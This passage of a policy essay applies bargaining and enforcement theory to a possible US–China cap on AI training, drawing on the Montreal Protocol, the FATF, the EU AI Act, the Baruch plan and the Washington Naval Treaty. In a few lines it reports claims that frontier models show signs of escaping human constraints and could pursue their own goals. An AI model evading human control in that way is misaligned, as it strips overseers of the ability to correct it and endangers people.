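When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed the treaty in 1997, 163 countries had ratified it. Every UN member now has. World use of the controlled chemicals has fallen about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that people credit the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

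Some members of the Montreal Protocol broke its rules. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs because its economy had collapsed, and the other members responded by limiting its exports and giving it money to close its factories. In 2018, scientists analysing air samples reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down on producers. The ozone layer changes slowly enough that a five-year delay in detection was tolerable, but such a delay would be very long for AI.

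### Was American leadership decisive?

A hegemonic stability theorist can make a good case that the United States was responsible for this. It was the largest producer and user of CFCs, and it had banned them in most aerosol cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. American negotiators pushed for deep cuts and the trade restrictions while Britain and France resisted. Members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that refused to act. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, began to support international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

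The United States also had enough at stake to act alone, so the countries involved formed what Olson called a privileged group. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits to Americans at about $1.4 trillion if no other country cut its CFCs and about $3.6 trillion if every country did.

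American leadership probably explains why the treaty came so early and was so strict, but it explains less about how the treaty spread. Washington alone could not have made China and India give up CFCs, and it was reluctant to pay into the fund that brought them in. The trade ban worked because dozens of countries applied it. It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that substitutes turned out to be cheap. In the example above, this would mean that a country lost closer to half a point than 2 by complying.

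### The Financial Action Task Force

Governments don't always have to impose the penalty themselves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of rich countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors review each country's laws and how well officials apply them. The FATF puts countries with serious failings on a "grey list" for closer monitoring and the worst cases on a "blacklist".

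The FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off its grey list on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the blacklist. The FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to make extra checks on dealings with Burma. It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

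Most countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) face no formal sanctions. In Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), banks and investors impose the penalty. They treat a listing as a warning about risk and may withhold money until the country changes its laws. This works only if they trust the FATF's judgement and the country wants foreign capital. Banks turn away risky customers to protect themselves, so nobody has to persuade them to help enforce the rules.

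Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, cite figures showing that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But these figures mostly reflect laws and regulations, and the FATF has found many countries much weaker at using them to catch criminals.

It is also uncertain whether markets make countries comply. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, presented preliminary results that cast doubt on the market explanation and said that earlier studies had done so too. Governments may reform because officials find blacklisting embarrassing, or because they fear a loss of investment that would never have happened. That fear would still be a kind of market enforcement, but a statistical study of listed countries could easily miss it, just as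 the record of nuclear sanctions leaves out states that the threat of sanctions deterred.

Much of the FATF's influence could also come from the dollar. The dollar is on one side of nearly nine-tenths of the world's currency trades, and foreign banks usually need an account at an American bank to make dollar payments. The PATRIOT Act, a US law passed after the attacks of September 2001, lets the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from those accounts. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) treats this law and American executive orders as central to how the regime grew. A bank in Singapore or Dubai therefore has reason to take the FATF's lists seriously even if its own government doesn't.

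Other financial centres also apply pressure. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the Commission's own mandate to identify high-risk countries, so the EU doesn't leave this to Washington. Large states are harder to list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, although Ukraine has asked it to. Several rich economies seem to run the FATF together, and the dollar makes their decisions much harder to ignore. Nobody has been able to test how well the FATF would work without the dollar.

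### Do agreements need penalties?

Penalties may matter less than these cases suggest if states mostly keep their promises anyway. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that they do, because governments negotiate treaties that suit them and then find it easier to follow the rules than to reconsider them every day. In their view, states usually break rules because the rules are unclear, because they lack the money or skill to comply, or because they need more time. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clearer rules and practical help over sanctions, which they thought were costly and mostly a waste of effort.

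George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because most agreements require little that states would not have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Each state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so a deeper agreement needs a stronger penalty. If they are right, perfect compliance with shallow treaties is very weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

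Climate agreements fit this reply well. Barrett noted in 2008 that nearly every country had joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and that members had complied perfectly, but the convention didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did require cuts from some rich countries, but the United States declined to join. Canada joined and promised a 6 per cent cut from 1990 levels, but by 2005 its emissions had risen by 25 per cent, and it later withdrew. Barrett concluded that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a lot of them, all at once. Negotiators often achieve one of these by giving up another, as when Canada and Japan got more generous accounting rules in return for ratifying Kyoto.

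The Montreal Protocol supports both sides of the debate. Russia breached it largely because it lacked the capacity to comply, and money helped end the breach, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But the treaty also required countries to close an industry, and its negotiators thought it needed a trade ban. Compliance with AI agreements probably also depends on both capacity and incentives. A small country that can't test frontier models needs trained staff more than it needs threats. A state that could gain a lead over its rivals by exceeding a training cap would have a motive to cheat even if the rules were clear.

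The broadest evidence on penalties comes from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, 82 of which had enough detail to pool. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not, on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that for these other treaties, enforcement was the only design choice linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

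That is less decisive than it sounds because it rests on very few treaties. The pooled studies covered 53 treaties, and Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the breakdown.

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade and finance** | 20 | 9 |
| **Environment** | 5 | 2 |
| **Human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security** | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding compares two environmental treaties with 31 others. Those two may have done better for other reasons, such as having an easier problem to solve. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that the trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

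In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification, and absent once a treaty came into force. If legal penalties were responsible, the effects should have grown once a treaty became binding. Hoffman takes this pattern as evidence that negotiating and signing influence governments through shared norms. It could also mean that governments sign when they are about to change their policies anyway.

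*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's protocol, set out the comparison before the researchers saw the data, which makes the result more credible. The result is a reason to include penalties in an AI treaty, though a weaker one than the number of studies would suggest. The transparency finding is not a reason to leave out inspections, because penalties depend on them.

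### Certifying national regulators

Trager and colleagues propose enforcing AI standards by restricting market access. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. One possible standard would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

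Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the US market if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the EU have related rules. An airline that wants to fly to these markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

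Certifying governments instead of companies also reduces the risk of espionage, because American officials would inspect American laboratories and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. The international body would check that both governments were carrying out their inspections. But each rival would have to trust the other's regulator, and a government that wanted its companies to exceed a limit could tell its inspectors to ignore violations. The arrangement therefore suits ordinary safety rules better than a training cap.

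To stop members from trading quietly with outsiders, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified state would lose its own certificate. Several members would then have to agree to ignore the ban, whereas normally they have to agree to enforce it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the same rule could cause the system to collapse if an important market left. In the ten-country example, a group of seven holds together because each member has six partners. If one leaves anyway, the remaining six have only five partners each and would all do better outside.

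The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a washing machine. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with electronics cleaned with CFCs but not containing any, and in 1993 they decided that banning such goods wasn't feasible. Members could more easily block AI services, such as paid access to a model over the internet, because those have an identifiable seller. Blocking sales wouldn't work as a penalty for models whose weights anyone can download, because they have no sales to lose.

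### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law to this. It covers companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally also test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order a model off the market. A developer that earns more than 3 per cent of its revenue in Europe would therefore lose more from a year's exclusion than from the largest fine.

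The act puts pressure on companies but places no obligations on their governments. American developers could follow it in Europe but not at home, though testing a model once for all markets is often cheaper. Companies can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did with a new one in 2024 because of uncertainty about the EU's rules. Europeans rely heavily on American models, so shutting one out would hurt European businesses as well as its developer.

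In 2026 the EU postponed part of the act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July, explains that the duties for "high-risk" systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Duties for the first group, which includes software for hiring and credit decisions, had been due to start in August 2026, and the amendment took effect six days before that deadline. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards weren't ready. President Trump had also threatened tariffs in 2025 on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the delay. The main duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, but the delay shows that a jurisdiction with a large market may hesitate to apply its own rules when they become expensive for it.

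A wider club would also need common rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that twenty governments covered much the same subjects but differed in almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea combined a definition based on the model's properties with a numerical threshold, and South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's.

### States that make their own chips and models

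Exclusion is weakest against the states that matter most for a training cap. Suppose one of the ten countries has a large home market, so trade with each of the others is worth only a third of a point to it. Even if all nine shut it out, it loses only 3 points. It would accept rules that reduced its payoff by 2 points, but not a cap that reduced it by 5.

China is close to this position in AI. Its developers have a vast home market, and many of them give away their model weights, so a ban on selling AI services abroad would cost them fairly little. The United States already withholds the best chips, so other countries have little more to threaten. A ban on all Chinese goods made with the help of AI would be a far bigger threat, since China exports well over $3 trillion of goods a year, but it would also be ruinous for the countries imposing it. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025,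 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American factories needed, and both sides backed down within months.

The United States would be no easier to exclude. The Basel Convention, which governs trade in hazardous waste, generally forbids members to trade in such waste with non-members. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it. Members may make separate agreements with outsiders, and enough have done so that the United States has lost little by staying out. Shepherd, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, suggested using similar trade clauses to bring the United States into a climate agreement, but members can easily make exceptions for a country they want to trade with, as they did under Basel. American AI companies may be more exposed than their government because they sell heavily in Europe and Asia, and they would lobby to keep those markets.

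Making the controlled good at home doesn't always protect a state from exclusion. China and India produced their own CFCs and still joined the Montreal Protocol, because the other members offered money and were the main source of the technology that would replace CFCs. An AI agreement would need to offer China something comparable. The obvious candidate is access to advanced chips, most of which the United States controls. Countries that host data centres but don't make the chips or the leading models, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, are much easier to pressure. A club could do so effectively if it included both the United States and China, but if only one of them joined, these countries could still turn to the other as a supplier.

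## Reaching a bargain while power is shifting

Even if the United States and China both wanted a cap on training, they would still have to agree on its level. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead of about seven months, while a cap high enough for Chinese developers to catch up would end it. Inspections and trade penalties can't settle this disagreement, because they only protect terms that states have already accepted.

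### Terms first, enforcement second

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every attempt at cooperation runs into a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem. Institutionalists had mostly asked whether states would keep a deal. Fearon added an earlier stage, in which two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep the deal or break it.

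Suppose a cap is worth 1 point a year in total. State A's share is x under its own favourite deal and y under B's. Each state loses c points a year while there is no deal, and both discount the future at a yearly rate of r. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + 2c − (x − y)]).

| How the two deals split the benefit | Each state's yearly loss without a deal | Discount rate | Average wait |
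|---|---|---|---|
| **60–40 or 40–60** | 0.1 | 10% | 2 years |
| **60–40 or 40–60** | 0.1 | 5% | 4 years |
| **80–20 or 20–80** | 0.1 | 10% | 10 years |
| **60–40 or 40–60** | 0.5 | 10% | 1.1 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the wait for a deal. A state that cares about the distant future has more reason to hold out, because it expects to enjoy better terms for longer and loses relatively little from a year's delay. Patience also makes a deal easier to enforce once it exists. Fearon concluded that states may find a regime harder to create the longer they expect it to last.

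A deal is also harder to enforce when its terms are bad for one state. With the figures in the first row, and a gain of 1.2 points a year from cheating, an equal split can hold with a detection lag of about six years. If one state gets only 20 per cent, the lag has to be under three years, because that state has less to lose. A weaker state has more to lose if the deal collapses, so it will keep to worse terms than a stronger one would. If the state with 20 per cent would lose 0.5 points a year without a deal, instead of 0.1, the lag could be over five years.

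The model exaggerates the problem by allowing only two deals. Real negotiators can agree on something in between, and if each side knew exactly what the other would accept, they might settle at once. Deadlines can also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. But in the Uruguay Round, they let several such deadlines pass.

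Fearon's best example is the early Cold War. Neither superpower expected the other to disappear, so repeated dealings should have favoured a deal, but both kept arming. This was partly because monitoring was difficult. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, also expected better terms later. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not give up for little in return.

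American officials can hope that chip controls will hold China back in AI. Chinese officials can find hope in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a September essay that describes the gap at the frontier as steadily narrowing. If each government thinks time is on its side, each has a reason to delay a deal. Such delay is hard to distinguish from distrust, because states that expect any deal to fail don't bargain seriously either.

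### A monopoly that couldn't get its terms

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, offered the United Nations a plan to give them up. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could produce material for a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all other nuclear work. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only in stages, once the controls were working.

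Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Whoever moved first would have been exposed. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

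Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, so perhaps no version of the plan would have satisfied him, and the case is weak evidence that better terms would have worked. It is much stronger evidence that a monopoly is not enough, since the United States was years ahead in the most important weapon of the age and could neither induce nor force the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet government expected the American monopoly to be temporary, and the United States had only about nine bombs and was sending its army home.

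### When one side expects to lose ground

The 1946 talks also raised the problem that a state may not want to keep a promise when the time comes. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* showed how this can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other and would be better off with a peaceful deal.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 point a year, and a fight would give the winner all of it but destroy a fifth of its value. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.48 points a year from fighting now. If it expects that chance to fall to 55 per cent, its rival will later be able to expect 0.36 a year from fighting and will have to accept a settlement worth that much. This leaves up to 0.64 for the declining state, more than the 0.48 it can expect from fighting now, so the rival can offer it enough to prevent a war.

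Now suppose the chance will fall to 20 per cent. The rival will later be able to get 0.64 by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.36. The rival would happily promise it 0.5 today, but once stronger it would have every reason to break the promise. A patient state therefore does better to fight while it can still expect 0.48. In general, it will fight if

fall in its chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed.

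Here the smaller fall gives 0.04 and the larger one 0.32, against a share destroyed of 0.2.

The rising rival could still offer the declining state the whole prize until power shifts. Whether that is enough depends on how soon the shift comes and how much the declining state cares about what happens afterward.

| Time until the chance falls from 60% to 20% | The declining state accepts only if it values next year, compared with this one, at no more than |
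|---|---|
| **1 month** | 8% |
| **1 year** | 81% |
| **5 years** | 96% |

Almost any government could be bought off if its decline took five years, but almost none could if it took one month, because there would be so little time to pay it.

Tingley tested this with students in *The Dark Side of the Future*. One player proposed a division of money, and the other could accept it or pay a fee to gamble for all of the money. The proposer's chance of winning the gamble rose from 30 to 70 per cent after the first round. Once the players had some experience, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it was likely to end. That difference could be due to chance, but it was clearer among offers of at least half the money, where the rejection rates were 61 and 45 per cent.

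Powell's argument also covers bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia's border defences in 1938 or advanced chips today. If Washington sold chips to China in return for a cap, it would have less to bargain with next time, and China could use them to train models if the cap broke down. A decisive lead in AI raises another difficulty because two states can't each have one. Powell points out that states could toss a coin for an indivisible prize, and both would prefer this to a fight with the same odds that destroyed part of it, but the loser wouldn't accept the result.

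A declining state does not always attack. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a letter to Dulles whether the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but he didn't start one. The United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly without fighting, and it later lost most of its remaining advantage the same way.

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that the danger of war is greatest around the time a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Leopoldo Nuti's account of the superpowers suggests that parity helped them agree. Both views can be right, because parity can be calm once both sides expect it to last, while the approach to it is dangerous if the leader thinks it is about to be overtaken and can still prevent it. The challenger's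 satisfaction also matters, as when Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war.

### Fixed ratios and who gains more

A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because its partner would gain more. In a formula Joseph Grieco proposed in 1988, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more. If an AI agreement were worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, the United States would value it at 3 − 2k and refuse if k were above 1.5.

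Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry fades as the number of states grows. If two of ten equal states cooperate and each gains 3, they stay level with each other and pull ahead of the other eight, so caring about relative position becomes a reason to cooperate. His reply is less reassuring for frontier AI, where only two countries are close to the lead.

Fearon treats relative gains as another form of Powell's problem. A state worries about its partner's gains because the partner can't credibly promise not to use them against it. Even then, the two could often divide the benefits so that neither gains on the other. In Grieco's trade cases, Fearon found little evidence that governments feared military threats or extortion, as opposed to simply wanting a better deal. Such fears are more plausible with AI because armies on both sides use it.

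The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with the problem by fixing relative strength. For every 5 tons of battleships that the United States and Britain could each have, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The ratios roughly matched the existing fleets, so no country had to give up its rank. Japan had asked for 3.5 but accepted 3 after the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read telegrams from Tokyo showing how much the Japanese delegates could concede, which removed much of the uncertainty that prolongs bargaining.

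The treaty stopped a battleship race for more than a decade, although the navies competed in cruisers until a 1930 treaty limited those too. The original treaty ended because Japan objected to its terms, and undetected cheating played little part. Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio, and by the 1930s Japan was conquering territory in China and wanted parity. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history.

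A ratio would be harder to set for AI than it was in 1922, when negotiators could count battleships. A ratio of chips would not account for better algorithms, and a ratio based on test scores could be out of date within months. Equal caps would favour whoever is behind, and a freeze would favour whoever is ahead.

### How sudden could the shift be?

Powell's problem is worst when power shifts quickly, so the chances of a bargain depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Chinese companies also want to build AI that improves itself, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 blog post by jacquesthibs. Zhipu wants its next model to be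 "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

One country's advantage could grow sharply even if the lag between the two countries stayed the same. Suppose Chinese laboratories are seven months behind American ones when AI tools triple the speed of American research, and they get the same tools seven months later. During those months, the Americans make 21 months of progress at today's pace, and the Chinese make seven. The Chinese are still seven months behind, but that lag now represents 21 months of progress at today's pace. If both countries got the tools at the same time, the Chinese would need little more than two months to cover the original gap.

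So far there is no sign of a runaway leader. Leading Chinese models have been catching up on the British institute's computer-security tests. If self-improvement were already compounding in one country, the gap should be growing. But public tests could miss decisive progress in models that a company hadn't released. Even with faster coding, experiments still require chips and time.

A shift in a month, as in the first row of the table above, therefore looks unlikely on present evidence, though a shift within a year or two is harder to rule out. A state that expects its rival to pull ahead also has the same reason to act early whether or not it is right.

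### Would a dominant developer bring stability?

Some people hope one side will win. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI, then offer its benefits to countries that agreed not to compete. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A clear leader could also slow down for safety tests, since nobody would be close behind.

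This proposal draws its appeal from hegemonic stability theory but doesn't meet the theory's conditions. Kindleberger and Krasner described a world in which one state was already dominant. They didn't claim that a race to become dominant is stable, and Powell's model suggests that it can be the most dangerous period. Every rival would know that it was about to lose its bargaining power and had limited time to act. Even if the leader became dominant safely, it would still have to persuade others that it would keep its promises once they could no longer resist. Baruch made much the same offer on behalf of the United States, which had a much longer lead.

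The race can also be dangerous without any attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and a careless winner risks a disaster for everyone. Teams took more risks the more they wanted to beat each other. They could also take more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take less care. Institutionalists generally expect information to help cooperation. It probably does when it shows that a rival is keeping to a limit, but information about rivals' capabilities may hinder cooperation when there is no limit to keep.

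### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it. The attacks could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to strikes on power supplies and data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threat is meant to deter, since no state should try for a monopoly if it expects sabotage. They recommend that states agree on how escalation would work, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake.

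The proposal is attractive because it needs neither a hegemon nor a treaty, and it gives the weaker side a way to hold the stronger one back. It also uses the threat of preventive action to keep the peace, whereas Powell's model treats preventive action as a failure of bargaining.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined how much AI progress would justify an attack. A state could also spread out or protect its computers. Jason Ross Arnold objected that intelligence agencies may not see a breakthrough in time, or may see one that isn't there. Without timely detection there is no deterrent, and a false alarm may lead a state to start a needless conflict.

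Powell's formula suggests a further objection, that less destructive sabotage is a more believable threat but also one that states will be tempted to carry out more often. If acting early destroys 20 per cent of the prize, a patient state attacks only when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If quiet sabotage destroys only 5 per cent, a fall of just over 5 points is enough.

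Sabotage may also only delay the program it targets. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in about 2010. Iran replaced them and later ran many more. Deterrence of this kind might slow a race enough to give negotiators time, but they would still have to work out what to agree on.

### Building it together

A joint project would try to prevent the shift in power instead of deterring it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that one multinational laboratory should do all the most advanced AI work, with a ban on such work everywhere else. If members shared control of the results, none would need to fear that another would develop the most advanced AI first.

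Baruch's authority would have been a joint project of this kind, so a new one would face the same difficulties. Members would have to decide who ran it, what happened to existing national laboratories and who disarmed first. Researchers could take what they learned home to a secret programme. CERN, the European physics laboratory often used as the model, is a limited guide because discovering a particle doesn't give one member power over the rest.

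Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a more useful precedent than the naval ratios because its terms could change without any member having to leave. The United States had most of the technology and started with 61 per cent of the ownership. Members' shares then followed their use of the system, so the American share fell as others used it more, and the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the vote. The Soviet Union didn't join, though, and set up a rival organisation. An AI project without China might likewise settle terms among allies but leave the most dangerous rivalry unchanged.

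### Can experts settle the terms?

The political scientist Peter Haas thought that governments often don't know what they want until experts explain the problem. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes, evidence and policy. His main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first saw pollution controls as a way for rich countries to hold back its industry, but it came to support them after marine scientists gained influence inside its government. In Haas's account, the countries where such experts had the most influence also did the most to comply.

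In Fearon's terms, experts can show governments that they can gain from a deal and that they lose a lot by going without one. Raising that loss from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first table cuts the average wait for a deal from two years to about one. But this evidence doesn't show the two sides which deal to choose.

AI has the beginnings of such a community. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on red lines, one of which was AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Some of this thinking has since reached governments. Nicolas Miailhe, who organises international meetings on AI safety, told 张 (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026) that China's new safety framework of September 2026 named both loss of control and malicious use. He thinks the two countries should draw common red lines around those two risks.

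The clearest Chinese statement came in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

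So the two governments now describe the danger more similarly, but their terms are no closer. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing down. It condemns export controls and small clubs of states, rejects any single regulatory template, and proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also concedes that a shared will to govern AI doesn't automatically turn into common rules, which is close to Fearon's point. The content of Trump's guardrails hasn't been published, and jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little.

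It is also unclear how deep the agreement about danger goes. Some readers took the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but take far greater intelligence less seriously. A company that thinks this way will worry more about misuse and accidents than about permanently losing control, and might see little point in a cap.

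### Waiting for a disaster

Perhaps only a crisis can make both sides accept terms they now reject. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study quoted at the start of this report. They argue that a shock can briefly weaken vetoes and make delay unacceptable, though they don't want a crisis or think one guarantees good rules.

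Their best case is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks failed in many major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to act, and regulators broadly understood how the damage was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had forums where they could meet. Within a few years they agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold and created a new board to monitor the financial system. But countries outside the main negotiations had little influence on rules that still affected them.

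Governments also moved quickly after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, and within five months they had negotiated one treaty on warning each other of accidents and another on sending help. But these treaties required little that states wouldn't have wanted to do anyway. Governments didn't adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports, without penalties. After Covid-19, which killed millions of people, governments needed more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations by then.

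In Fearon's model, a crisis makes having no deal worse for the states, so they should stop haggling sooner. This works best if the crisis hurts both about equally. If an American AI model disabled Chinese hospitals, or Chinese officials merely believed it had, the two governments might find it harder to agree on anything. A disaster that left one side much weaker would also create the kind of sudden shift in power Powell warns about.

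Smaller shocks don't seem to be enough. The *Qiushi* essay describes automated AI attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and flaws in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. It blames incompatible rules on reporting such flaws for delaying the response. The two governments have since talked about an incident channel, but not about binding limits. The worst kind of crisis, a permanent loss of control, would leave nobody able to learn from it.

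Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now, with draft treaties, agreed red lines, and technical ways to shut models down. Governments would still have to bargain over a draft treaty, only earlier. But it may be easier to agree on emergency rules before anyone knows whose model will fail. A government that could either cause an accident or be harmed by one has some reason to choose rules it could accept in both cases.

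## Whether institutions last when the leading state withdraws

Even after governments agreed on an AI treaty, it might not survive the next change of president in Washington. Whether institutions last after the leading state withdraws is the main disagreement between institutionalists and hegemonic stability theorists, who expect institutions to persist for a while and then decay. There is now more evidence on this than Keohane had in 1984, because the United States has left dozens of international bodies since January 2025 and has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals court closed since 2019.

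### Why an institution might outlive its founder

An institution can be worth keeping even if it would no longer be worth founding. Suppose ten states want a shared centre for testing AI models, which would cost 500 to set up and 60 a year to run. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the set-up cost amounts to another 50 a year, so the centre is worth founding only if it brings more than 110 a year in benefits. The leading state would get 40 a year and the other nine 10 each, a total of 130, so they build it. If the leader then leaves, the remaining nine still get 90 a year. That would not have justified founding the centre, but the states have already spent the 500, and 90 is more than the 60 it costs to run.

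Fast progress in AI could weaken this protection. If new kinds of model forced the nine to spend another 35 a year on tests, they would be paying 95 for benefits of 90 and would do better to close the centre. The example also assumes that the centre is as useful to them without the leader, which would be untrue if American companies stopped letting it test their models.

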